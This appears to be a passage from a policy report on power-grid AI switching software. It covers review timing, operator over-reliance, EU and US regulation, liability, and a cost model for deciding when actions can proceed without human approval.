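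A 10-minute approval on a quiet shift is fast enough for the smaller overload, but a 20-minute approval during a major disturbance is too slow for either overload. The software may also need time to find a plan. Koster and colleagues' design for an unplanned outage allows up to five minutes for this, which would leave only about two minutes to spare in the best case.

The manual in the ACAT pilot allowed 15 minutes to correct the more serious low-voltage problems and 30 minutes for high voltage. Other time limits can be looser or much tighter. A line with a two-hour emergency rating leaves plenty of time for a review, but in the 2011 blackout in the US Southwest, relays disconnected two overloaded transformers within 40 seconds.

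Operators can save time by reviewing likely actions in advance. An operator who studied an action that afternoon might need only half a minute to notice the alert, a minute and a half to confirm that conditions still match, and three minutes to execute. That five-minute total would be just enough for the larger overload. But the afternoon's forecast may have been wrong, so the evening's problem may not be the one the operator prepared for. A crew may also have arrived since the review.

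### What makes a review effective

Operators need enough time to review each recommendation, so a grid company should measure how long reviews take on busy shifts and limit how many recommendations one person handles at once. It should also specify who has the authority to approve or reject each action. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that people need to know which decisions are theirs, even when an AI confidently offers to make them.

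The operator also needs a source of information outside the software, such as a phone call to the substation or a separate meter. Without one, the operator is unlikely to catch errors in the data that the recommendation and the simulation both use.

An explanation from the software is a poor substitute for checking the recommendation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A display could therefore show which line would be most heavily loaded after the proposed action, its limit, and the outage that would cause that loading. An operator can check those details more easily than a general argument that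 the plan is safe.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. This could take most of the time available in a control room, so it suits an evening planning session better than an urgent overload. In urgent cases, the software could prompt the operator to name the biggest danger before it shows its plan.

Showing operators several options, as GridOptions does, may also help. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this makes better use of operators' expertise than giving them a single plan to accept or reject. The design is sensible, but the tests at TenneT didn't compare it with a single recommendation.

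Operators also need practice at rejecting bad advice. None of the experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis trained participants by exposing them to automation failures. A grid company could do this in its training simulator by mixing harmful recommendations with good ones, so that an operator can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything. A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often an operator catches errors. If an operator catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent.

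Finally, the grid company should record how often operators override the software and what happens afterwards. In the opening example, operators reject 61 of 1,000 recommendations, an override rate of 6.1 per cent. Someone who rejected 61 at random would have the same override rate but would stop only about one of the 20 harmful actions. A rate near zero is just as ambiguous. The software may be excellent, or the operators may be approving everything, which is the kind of nominal human control that NERC warns about.

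Engineers can find out which by simulating the rejected actions and investigating a sample of the approved ones. The sample has to be large. In the example, operators approve 939 recommendations, 8 of them harmful, and a random check of 100 would have about a 40 per cent chance of missing all 8. Engineers would detect a careless review process much sooner by planting errors in the simulator.

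## What do laws and official guidance require?

None of the main laws and reliability standards for power grids in the EU and North America requires a person to approve every switching action that software proposes. They hold the grid company responsible for running the grid safely and let it decide how much to automate. Official guidance gives more direct advice about human approval, but a grid company can ignore it without penalty.

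The binding rules include the EU's AI Act, the reliability standards set by NERC, and a reporting order that New York's utility regulator issued in September 2026. The advice includes a NERC white paper, guidance from the British energy regulator Ofgem, and CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with other US agencies and those of six allied countries. They apply to different uses of AI:

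| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Maintenance forecast | Recommended switching action | Automatic execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from December 2027 | Usually not covered | Covered if the software counts as a safety component | Same test, but easier to meet |
| NERC rules on control-room staff | Yes, for transmission | Not covered | A certified operator must be on duty | No explicit rule for AI |
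| NERC rule on remedial action schemes | Yes, for transmission | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the scheme responds to predetermined conditions |
| NERC cybersecurity rules | Yes, for transmission | Mostly protect the data | Covered if an error could affect the grid within 15 minutes | Covered |
| New York order | Yes, but only requires reports | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| NERC white paper | No | Not its subject | Operator should have the final input | Same advice |
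| CISA's joint guidance | No | Covered, with an example | Covered | Advises limits |
| Ofgem guidance | No | Covered | Covered | Covered |

### When the EU AI Act applies

Most duties in the AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments passed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027.

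The Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so an ordinary protection relay or remedial action scheme falls outside it. A neural network doing the same job could fall within it.

It is less clear whether switching software is a safety component. The 2024 text of the EU AI Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An explanatory recital describes the term more narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls.

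A model that disconnects a transformer when it detects a dangerous fault would probably meet both descriptions. A program that changes the grid's topology to reduce congestion costs is harder to classify. It fits the recital poorly because its purpose is economic, but a bad action could overload a line and cut off a hospital. That seems to satisfy the second half of the definition, so a cautious grid company would treat the program as high-risk.

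A maintenance tool usually wouldn't qualify. If a model ranks 1,000 transformers for inspection and puts one too low on the list, the relays still protect that transformer and the usual oil tests continue. That could change if the company stopped oil tests for all transformers with low scores, because the model would then be doing part of the work of a safety system.

A system listed in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must document why it thinks the exemption applies.

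Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intended. If a grid company buys a tool intended for planning inspections but uses it to decide which equipment to disconnect, the new use could make the system high-risk. The company would then take on the provider's duties. A grid company that builds its own high-risk software has those duties from the start.

### What Article 14 requires

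Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

These abilities must be proportionate to the risk and circumstances. The grid company must also give the job to people with the necessary training and authority.

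None of this requires a person to approve each action. Of the four levels of automation, advisory and approval-required systems fit Article 14 most easily, because the person can reject what the system proposes. An act-unless-vetoed system could also comply if the operator has enough time and information to use the veto. An automatic system is harder to fit because nobody can override an action that takes a tenth of a second. The provider would have to argue that monitoring, limits and a way to stop further actions are proportionate oversight.

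Other duties in the EU AI Act may matter as much as Article 14. The grid company must keep the system logs it controls for at least six months. The provider must report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it. Breaching the duties for high-risk systems can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

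The high-risk rules have two large limits. For electricity systems, the provider normally checks its own compliance, without an outside body. Software on the market before the December 2027 date also generally stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. A switching tool that enters service in 2026 could therefore run for years without meeting Article 14.

Europe's existing grid rules apply in the meantime. The EU's System Operation Guideline, binding since 2017, requires transmission grid companies to follow the N-1 rule, train and certify their control-room staff, and coordinate actions that affect their neighbours. These duties are the same whether a switching action comes from a person or a program.

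### NERC's rules for people and automatic schemes

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act makes NERC's standards binding in the United States. FERC's *2025 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) explains that the standards need FERC's approval. The law excludes facilities used for local distribution, so most FLISR systems are outside NERC's standards, even though they are some of the most common software that switches without sign-off.

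For transmission, the standard TOP-001 requires each grid company to act, or instruct others to act, to keep its area reliable. PER-003 requires the company to staff its real-time control positions with NERC-certified people. NERC defines an "operating instruction" as a command from operating personnel and doesn't count a discussion of options as a command, so a recommendation on a screen becomes an instruction only when a certified person issues it.

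These rules were written on the assumption that a person is in charge, but they don't explicitly ban software from acting. Control rooms have long used programs that adjust generation automatically every few seconds. If an AI system opened the wrong breaker, the grid company would still have a duty to keep the area reliable, so it couldn't defend itself by saying that no certified operator had given the order.

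TOP-001 also requires companies to give their control-room operators the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and control equipment. An operator could use this authority to postpone work on the control system during a storm. It is much less clear whether it covers changes a vendor makes to a model on the vendor's own servers.

PRC-012, the standard for remedial action schemes, comes closest to a rule about automatic execution. The reliability coordinator must review each new or functionally modified scheme before it enters service. The review covers the conditions that trigger the scheme, the actions it takes, and what happens if a component fails or the scheme operates by mistake. Planners must re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years. The scheme's owner must test it periodically and analyse each operation or failure.

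NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme covers only schemes that respond to predetermined conditions. A neural network that trips one generator when it predicts instability might meet that definition. An agent that can reconfigure any substation fits it poorly, because nobody has set the agent's triggers in advance. Engineers could make such an agent easier to review by limiting it to a short list of permitted actions and conditions. Retraining a model might also count as a functional modification and require a new review.

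### Cybersecurity rules and the 2026 audits

NERC's cybersecurity standards, known as CIP, apply to computer systems whose failure or misuse could harm the transmission grid within 15 minutes. Companies classify these systems as high, medium or low impact, and the strictest rules apply to the first two groups.

A program that recommends a fix for an ongoing overload probably meets the 15-minute test, because an operator could act on bad advice almost immediately. A forecast that a transformer will fail within three months doesn't meet it, and a tool that plans tomorrow's topology may not either, even though its plan will eventually lead to breaker switching. A tool that doesn't meet the test can still come under some of the rules if it runs on the same protected network as the control system or uses sensitive information about that system.

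FERC also tightened the rules for low-impact systems in March 2026, when it approved a new standard, CIP-003-11, to reduce the risk of attackers compromising them (Federal Register, 2026).

On 13 October 2026, FERC staff published lessons from that year's cybersecurity audits. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026) reports that the auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks covered by the CIP standards. The audited companies generally controlled the tools' access, but in different ways.

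FERC staff's examples of "super intelligence" tools are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* (2026). The finding is therefore mainly about general-purpose assistants that may access control systems or sensitive information about them, and isn't evidence that AI is switching power lines.

FERC staff linked the tools to three requirements of CIP-004-7, which cover granting access, revoking it, and protecting information about control systems. The standard was designed for human users. Companies must authorise a person's access according to need, check the records regularly, and remove the access when the person leaves. These rules are harder to apply to an AI assistant. If it works through an engineer's account, it may be able to read everything the engineer can, and the log may not show which of them opened a file. FERC's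 report doesn't create a new standard for this problem.

The audits also found that some affiliates and contractors controlled several companies' power stations from a single point. Together the stations met the criteria for medium impact, but each company had rated its own systems as low impact. This finding wasn't about AI, but a vendor whose switching software runs at ten small grid companies could create the same problem, since each company would assess only its own share of the risk.

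### What the guidance adds

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operation says that the operator should have the final input, and warns against arrangements in which a person is in control "in name only". This is closer to a rule requiring human sign-off than anything in NERC's binding standards, but a white paper can't be enforced. It also leaves grid companies with the difficult task of showing that their operators can recognise a bad recommendation in the time available.

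On 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. They advise infrastructure companies to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, because of the safety risks and possible delays. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

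The word "limit" still allows some automatic control. The agencies recommend caution with AI that directly influences equipment, since a problem can grow before operators notice it. Where AI is changing the control logic itself, they suggest using safety thresholds or independent sensor readings to trigger human involvement. They also want companies to set performance levels below which the equipment returns to conventional automation or manual control.

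The guidance is more lenient about maintenance forecasts. In its main example, a predictive maintenance model has read-only access to equipment data and recommends when to take equipment out of service, but can't send commands. A separate statistical check looks for unusual predictions, a dashboard tracks the model's performance, and a log records its timestamped inputs and outputs. The company also tests the system for security weaknesses and restricts its network connections.

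Read-only access prevents a faulty model from operating a breaker directly. A person can still act on a wrong forecast, so the agencies recommend putting the model's output through the company's existing change-management process. They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI system, so that the AI system doesn't need a permanent connection into the network.

A second, weaker example describes a fictional company that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures and aims to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The only risk it lists from incorrect predictions is replacing equipment too early. A missed failure could be much worse, especially if the company has reduced its routine inspections. Elsewhere, the agencies advise companies to find out how often the system misses problems and to compare false alarms with the base rate. These checks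 would expose most of the flaws in a claim such as "98% accuracy".

The agencies also suggest that contracts require vendors to disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and allow customers to switch AI features off. The guidance is voluntary, but a grid company can make these terms binding by putting them in the contract.

In May 2025, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector. It asks companies to aim for AI that is safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable, and to match their governance, risk management and staff skills to the risk of each use. A maintenance forecast would therefore normally need lighter controls than a program that operates breakers. The guidance adds no new legal duties and doesn't require any particular level of automation for switching. Companies' licence conditions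 and existing safety and cybersecurity law apply with or without AI.

### New York's inventory

Because federal reliability law excludes local distribution, state regulators have an important role in overseeing software such as FLISR. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities, including Con Edison and National Grid, to report every use of AI in their operations. King (2026) reports in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* that utilities are using AI for tasks including inspections, outage modelling and customer service.

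According to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* (2026), each utility must file a description of the AI system, its purpose and "the level of human oversight". In a second filing, the utility must disclose its policies on AI use, including those on testing before deployment and staff's ability to override the system. Both filings were due on 16 November 2026, unless the Commission's secretary granted an extension.

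The order covers all three uses of AI, from forecasting to automatic execution, but it only requires disclosure. A utility could report that its software switches lines without sign-off and still comply. The Commission plans to review the disclosed practices against each utility's existing duty to provide safe and reliable service, so the filings could lead to stricter rules.

It is unclear how often utilities will have to update the inventory. The order itself requires only the two November filings, but The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes reports twice a year, and the Commission's chair also said they would be semiannual. Dennis Dibari, who presented the order for the regulator's staff, called it "step zero" and said he would propose updates as new uses emerged. Without updates, an inventory could still list a tool as advisory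 after the utility had let it act alone.

Arizona is at an earlier stage. In March 2026, a member of its utility commission opened an inquiry into how utilities use AI in areas including forecasting, storm response and distribution systems. The commission scheduled a workshop with EPRI and four utilities for October.

### Who pays for an approved mistake

Suppose a vendor's software recommends closing a tie between two lines. The database contains the wrong limit for one of them, the control-room operator approves the action, and the line fails. The failure destroys a $5 million transformer, injures a passer-by and leaves 20,000 customers without power. None of the AI rules above settles who should pay, so that depends on who brings the claim and under which law.

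A regulator investigating a violation would normally start with the grid company. NERC's standards apply to companies that own, operate or use the transmission grid, which usually excludes software vendors. US penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. A grid company can contract work out to a vendor but remains responsible for complying.

Customers who lose power may recover very little in damages. In New York, utilities' terms of service have traditionally protected them from outage claims based on ordinary negligence, but not gross negligence. In *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981), the state's highest court upheld a jury's finding that Con Edison had been grossly negligent in the 1977 blackout. If a similar case involved AI, a court might ask whether the operator had enough time and information to check the AI's recommendation, and whether the company knew that its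 operators approved almost all of the AI's recommendations.

California courts have held utilities liable for property damage from fires caused by their equipment, even when the utilities were not negligent. Under that rule, whether a person or a program closed the breaker would make little difference to a homeowner's claim.

The grid company could try to recover its own losses from the vendor, but the contract may cap the vendor's liability. If the cap is $500,000, the grid company would have to pay at least 90 per cent of the transformer's cost. The vendor could also argue that the operator's approval was the final safeguard, or that the grid company supplied the wrong limit. Operators would rarely have to pay, since employers are usually liable for mistakes their staff make at work.

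In Europe, the injured passer-by may have a stronger claim against the vendor. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by defective software won't have to prove that its developer was negligent. But only individuals can claim under the directive, and it excludes damage to property used solely for business, so the grid company couldn't use it to claim for the transformer. A proposed AI liability directive might have made some negligence claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

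CISA and its partners advise companies to define everyone's roles in advance to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. A contract for switching software could specify who maintains the line limits, who tests updates and who keeps the logs. It should also cover cases where an operator rejects the software's recommendation. If operators have to explain their decisions only when they overrule the software, approving a doubtful action is safer for them personally, even when it puts the grid at greater risk.

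### Gaps in the rules

None of these rules sets a minimum precision or recall for failure forecasts, or a maximum rate of harmful switching recommendations. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without specifying a number. CISA and its partners note that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing rather than industrial equipment. The rules also don't require grid companies to test their operators with planted errors.

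Companies can also easily miss the point at which a tool stops needing human approval and starts acting automatically. Ampyx Cyber recommends a new review whenever a tool's permissions or human approval points change, because a single setting can allow an advisory tool to take action. It adds that most companies' procedures have no agreed list of AI changes that should trigger a review. A grid company could therefore approve a tool for advisory use and later enable automatic execution without repeating the tests that the new role requires.

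## When should an action be carried out without human sign-off?

The law mostly lets grid companies decide which actions need human sign-off, and people who run or study power grids disagree about how to decide. Some want control-room operators to keep every decision they make now. Others would let software do more as it proves reliable, and still others would automate only simple actions that engineers have studied beforehand.

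### The case for keeping operators in charge

Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, wrote on 19 October in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that PJM isn't talking about autonomous operation of the grid and that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever". He wants AI to give operators more time and better data, for example by improving forecasts and outage plans. Relays already trip lines on PJM's grid without human approval, so he is presumably referring to decisions that operators make now.

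Another reason to require human sign-off is accountability. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) adapts an agent trained to run a simulated grid alone so that it advises an operator instead. The agent suggests topology changes in under three seconds, and the operator confirms one or none, so that a person stays in control and answerable for the result. The paper notes that grid companies deal with most congestion in advance. That is a good argument for requiring sign-off on the next day's plan, but a weaker one for requiring it just after a line has tripped.

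Operators may also lose their understanding of the grid if they stop making decisions. Marot and colleagues argue that an AI assistant should strengthen operators' expertise and leave them in control. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from a working group that Marot led, warns that people may understand less about the effects of AI-driven decisions when there is less oversight. The worry is reasonable, but it draws on experience in financial markets, where AI is more common, and is not a finding about grids.

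Choi (2026), who leads engineering on the control-room language model eGridGPT, adds a technical objection in *Control Room of the Future*. The grid follows physical laws while AI gives probabilistic outputs, and an extreme event may be unlike anything in the AI's training.

Operators seem less opposed to automation than one might expect from these arguments. For *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators, who saw automation as essential but worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. They were hesitant partly because of bad experiences with outdated systems and too many tools.

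### Letting autonomy grow with experience

Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, a guide from Idaho National Laboratory, advise grid companies to start small, demonstrate value and build confidence before trying complex uses of AI. They still describe AI as an assistant to human judgement, and they expect autonomous grid control to be more than three to five years away. NSTAR took a similar approach with much simpler software, testing fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) with operator approval before making it automatic.

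The strongest reason to automate further is speed. Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, lists automation "especially in emergency condition" among the functions of a future control room, because operators need the most help in emergencies. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) considers learned agents suitable for emergency control because they can propose actions quickly, and suggests that people may eventually supervise the automation.

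Kroposki and Choi, who work at the same US laboratory, make points that support opposite conclusions about human sign-off. Emergencies leave the least time for it, but because they are rare and varied, they also provide the least evidence that a learned model can be trusted. Kroposki asks how engineers can validate AI's performance.

In an experiment described in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024), researchers trained an algorithm on data from the eastern North American grid and put its reliability at 85 per cent. Human experts' confidence scores predicted some of the algorithm's behaviour that its own scores couldn't. A grid company therefore shouldn't let software act alone just because its confidence score is high. Yousu Chen, who led the laboratory's wider study of machine learning for the grid, still thinks running models close to the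 equipment could make instant decisions feasible.

Some vendors want less human sign-off. In *Stop Optimizing Start Deciding*, a DTECH conference session, Jenny Bulach of Octave calls "human-bottlenecked execution" a trap and argues that people should supervise execution instead. Octave has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but approval is a real bottleneck when it takes 20 minutes and a line will overheat in six.

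### Automating only what engineers have studied

Bastianel, Ergun and Roald propose in *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* that grid companies choose from a few topologies that engineers have already studied. A power flow calculation isn't enough to show that a topology is suitable. Engineers also need short-circuit and dynamic studies, which they can't run for thousands of options in real time. On a test grid, choosing from a short list cut generation costs by up to 0.147 per cent. The paper doesn't address who should approve a topology, but a grid company would need the same studies before letting software switch between topologies without human sign-off.

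*New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes an automatic controller with narrow limits that the French grid company RTE has built. Each controller covers about ten substations. It measures the effect of its actions and keeps correcting them, but it follows targets set by control-room systems. According to *Projects for digital flexibilities to optimize the existing and future physical infrastructure* (2026), NAZA can automatically reduce the output of wind and solar farms, which lets local grids connect more of them with less new construction.

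*Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries* describes how a related RTE project divides the work. A local controller sends orders to a battery and nearby power plants every five seconds, but it has no forecast, so it can't prepare for future problems. A separate scheduler checks the N-1 rule and, for example, discharges the battery so that it has room to absorb power later.

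Marot and colleagues, also at RTE, argued for keeping operators in control. The two approaches are compatible, since NAZA makes small corrections in one area while the assistant helps with choices that can affect the whole grid. Most of the disagreement is about actions in between, such as rerouting power within ten minutes of an unexpected outage.

### A rule for comparing review with immediate action

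A simple calculation helps with those cases. It needs six estimates:

- $q$ is the chance that the software's proposal is right.
- $W$ is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead.
- $m$ is the chance that a reviewer approves a wrong proposal.
- $r$ is the chance that a reviewer rejects a right one.
- $D$ is the loss from delaying a right action while someone reviews it.
- $L$ is the loss if a needed action never happens.

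Acting at once has an expected loss of $(1-q)W$. With a review, the expected loss is $(1-q)mW$ from wrong proposals that the reviewer approves, plus $q[(1-r)D + rL]$ from delaying or rejecting right ones. Acting at once is therefore better when

$$(1-q)(1-m)W < q\,[(1-r)D + rL].$$

The left side is the harm the review prevents, and the right side is the harm it causes. The rule assumes that rejecting a wrong proposal causes no harm.

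Take two invented cases. In both, the software is right 99 per cent of the time, a wrong action costs $5 million, and reviewers approve 30 per cent of wrong proposals and reject 5 per cent of right ones. The review therefore prevents an average of $35,000 of harm per proposal. The cases differ only in the costs of delay and inaction:

| | Disconnection on a maintenance warning | Fast overload |
|---|---|---|
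| Loss from delay, $D$ | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Loss from never acting, $L$ | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Harm caused by the review | $1,931 | $198,000 |
| Expected loss if the software acts at once | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss with a review | $16,931 | $213,000 |
| Expected loss if nobody ever acts | $19,800 | $198,000 |

Review is clearly better than acting at once for the disconnection, but automatic action is clearly better for the overload, because the damage happens before a review ends. A 99 per cent success rate is optimistic for the disconnection, since most failure warnings are false. A lower rate would strengthen the case for review.

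The rule compares only two options, so the last row is easy to overlook. In the disconnection case, review beats ignoring the software by less than $3,000 per proposal. If reviewers approved more than about 36 per cent of wrong proposals, the grid company would do better to ignore the software.

As $m$ approaches 1, the left side of the rule approaches zero and the review adds only delay. With $m$ at 0.99, reviewing the disconnection would prevent $500 of harm and cause $1,931. Under a literal reading of the rule, the system should then act at once, at an expected loss of $50,000, even though never acting would cost only $19,800. When a review is useless, it can therefore be better to improve the review or forbid the action than to automate it.

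The software also has to be reliable enough to be worth using in an emergency. If a switching tool were right 85 per cent of the time, the rate Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found in its experiment, automatic action in the fast-overload case would cost $750,000 on average, compared with $395,000 for review and $170,000 for doing nothing.

### What the calculation leaves out

The success rate $q$ is hard to measure for rare events. In the disconnection case, acting at once beats review only if the software is right more than 99.94 per cent of the time. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 5,400 correct proposals in a row, or nearly 15 years of daily proposals. For the fast overload, automatic action is the best of the three options once the software is right more than 96.2 per cent of the time, and showing this with the same confidence would take only 77 correct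 proposals in a row.

This is a problem for granting autonomy based on performance. The 77 proposals would have to address fast overloads under realistic conditions, and a grid company might see only a few of those a year. Simulations can supply more cases, but they can contain the same errors about the grid as the software.

The loss from a wrong action is even harder to estimate because a few mistakes can cascade. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 wrong actions cost $1 million each, and one starts a $4 billion blackout, the low estimate for the US cost of the 2003 blackout. The average loss is about $5 million, as in the examples. A company with records of 100 wrong actions would have about a 90 per cent chance of having seen no blackout. If so, it would estimate the average loss at $1 million, and acting without review would look five times safer than it is.

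The reviewer's error rate also depends on the situation. Operators will probably miss more wrong proposals when they are busy, or when the software has been right for months. A grid company that measures $m$ in a quiet training session may therefore underestimate how many they would miss during a storm.

A formula that assigns a monetary value to a line worker's life could justify energising a line that might have a crew on it if enough customers were waiting for power. Grid companies don't accept that trade, and they shouldn't let software make it. The software should always rule out an action if there is a maintenance tag or an unconfirmed crew location, and apply the formula only to the actions that remain.

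### What should happen if nobody answers?

An act-unless-vetoed system, which gives a person limited time to object before it acts, is a compromise between sign-off and automatic action. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the time-limited veto comes from the ten-level automation scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely.

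Suppose an overload will damage a line in about 15 minutes. The software proposes an action and gives the operator ten minutes to respond. Waiting costs $2,000, never acting costs $200,000, and the other figures are the same as before. The expected losses depend on how often the operator finishes a review in time:

| Operator finishes in time | Automatic | Act unless vetoed | Approval required |
|---|---|---|---|
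| 80% of the time | $50,000 | $31,800 | $61,000 |
| 20% of the time | $50,000 | $46,900 | $163,800 |

When operators usually have time to review an action, the best option here is to let the system act unless they veto it. They can stop many wrong actions, and the right ones go ahead even if nobody responds. This arrangement is only slightly better than automatic action if operators rarely have time, so a grid company should use it only for actions it would be willing to automate.

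If no one responds to a request for approval, and the small cost of waiting is ignored, the software should act when the expected loss from acting, $(1-q)W$, is less than the expected loss from not acting, $qL$. Otherwise, it should wait for approval. For this overload, the expected loss is $50,000 from acting and $198,000 from not acting, so the software should act. For the earlier disconnection, the expected loss from not acting is only $19,800, so the software should wait for approval.

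The veto window has to be long enough for a real review. Under the earlier time budget, two minutes would rarely be enough, and six windows running at once would be little better. The software should start the countdown only after the proposal appears on a working display, and should limit how many proposals wait at once.

### Approving actions in advance

A grid company can also have people approve a class of actions in advance. Engineers can then spend days on the short-circuit and dynamic studies that an operator couldn't do in ten minutes. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes this as a shift from supervising software while it runs to governing it beforehand. It argues that an organisation shouldn't give an agent more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to be accountable for, even if the agent is capable of more.

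In the earlier FLISR example, software restores power to section C of a damaged line by closing a tie to a neighbouring line. Engineers could approve this in advance under the following conditions:

- Sensors place the fault in section B, and both switches around B report that they are open.
- Neither the tie nor section C has a maintenance tag.
- The neighbouring line would stay at least 0.5 megawatts below its 9-megawatt limit, even if every solar panel in C were off.
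- The software closes the tie only once per fault.
- The approval expires after six months, or as soon as anyone changes the equipment or the software.

The condition about solar panels prevents the overload described earlier. Software that applied it would predict 9.5 megawatts on the neighbouring line and refer the decision to an operator, whereas software that did not account for the panels would close the tie.

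*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which covers AI agents in general, includes a level at which users specify beforehand when an agent must ask for approval. It leaves open how to recognise a consequential action that nobody listed, and how to keep people from giving meaningless approvals. For switching, a list of permitted actions largely solves the problem of unlisted actions, because anything missing from the list needs sign-off. Approval of the list can itself be meaningless, though, if engineers approve 500 actions without studying each one.

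Advance approval can also keep operators involved. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe automation in which software provides simple functions that operators can easily understand and combine as they choose. An operator might turn on automatic restoration for ten lines before a storm and leave it off for an eleventh where crews are working. If something fails, Leyli-abadi and colleagues want the system to fall back to a lower level of automation where people can control each step.

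*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes software that may act alone within set limits from software that may also delegate its authority to other agents. A grid company has good reason to rule out delegation for switching, because allowing it would require engineers to study every program that might send the command.

### Applying this to five actions

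When choosing a level of automation, it is useful to consider how soon delay causes harm, whether anyone can undo the effects as well as move the switch back, how much of the grid a mistake could affect, and whether the software or a person can check the proposal against reliable information before acting. *Separating Capability from Permission* warns that reversibility depends heavily on the application. Programmers can undo a change to stored code, but a command to a chemical plant may have permanent effects, and the same is true of many switching actions.

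| Action | Time before delay causes harm | Reversibility | Reach of a mistake | How easy it is to check | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a fault | A fraction of a second to a few minutes | Usually good | Usually one line or section | Good, from measured fault current | Automatic |
| Rerouting power around an overload | Minutes to a day | Good unless other equipment trips | Possibly a whole region | Good if the grid data are right | Approval required; act unless vetoed for urgent actions that engineers have studied |
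| Disconnecting equipment on a failure forecast | Usually weeks, sometimes hours | Usually good, but the grid has less margin meanwhile | Local, unless something else fails | Poor for the forecast, better after an oil test or inspection | Advisory; approval required if gas is rising quickly |
| Shedding load | Under a second if frequency is collapsing, minutes for many overloads | Power can return, but some harm to customers can't be undone | Thousands of customers or more | Good for low frequency, harder for other problems | Automatic for low frequency and studied schemes; otherwise approval required |
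| Re-energising a line after a fault or repair | Rarely urgent enough to skip checks | None if someone is touching the line | Local but possibly fatal | Poor without people at the site | Approval required, after a check at the site |

Rerouting is the hardest of these actions to classify. Westerbeck and colleagues report that operators at both transmission grid companies they worked with still choose topologies manually from experience. Most rerouting is planned ahead, so waiting for approval causes little delay. Automatic rerouting makes more sense for a few previously studied responses to sudden outages, when the software can confirm that the grid still resembles the one in the studies.

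Jones and colleagues rate uses of AI by the consequences of failure, and their ratings broadly match the table. They give predictive maintenance the lowest of four ratings, fault location and outage management the second highest, and autonomous grid control the highest. They rate predictive maintenance lowest because engineers review each forecast before scheduling work and the usual maintenance continues. A grid company therefore can't use this rating to justify removing that review.

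The same guide gives two ratings to software that calculates switching sequences. The rating is low for planned maintenance, since people have plenty of time to review the sequence, but high during an outage, since an error could damage equipment or endanger workers. A grid company may therefore need to give the same program different permissions in these two situations.

Fault isolation looks like an exception, because the table suggests automatic action even though Jones and colleagues rate AI fault location as high-consequence. They worry that a wrong location could send crews to the wrong place, prolong an outage or, in dry areas, delay switching off a dangerous line. Simple fault-current measurements are easier to trust than a model's estimate. If the two conflict, the software can leave the whole line off and ask an operator.

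Re-energising a line needs the most caution because the system often lacks information about people nearby. Sensors may show that a fault has cleared but not that a child is standing beside a fallen wire. Utilities already accept this risk on many lines by using automatic reclosers. After a recloser's attempts fail, or after a crew has worked on the line, someone at the site should confirm that it is clear before anyone restores power. FLISR can still restore power to undamaged sections automatically if engineers have approved the action in advance and the software can confirm that the damaged section is isolated.
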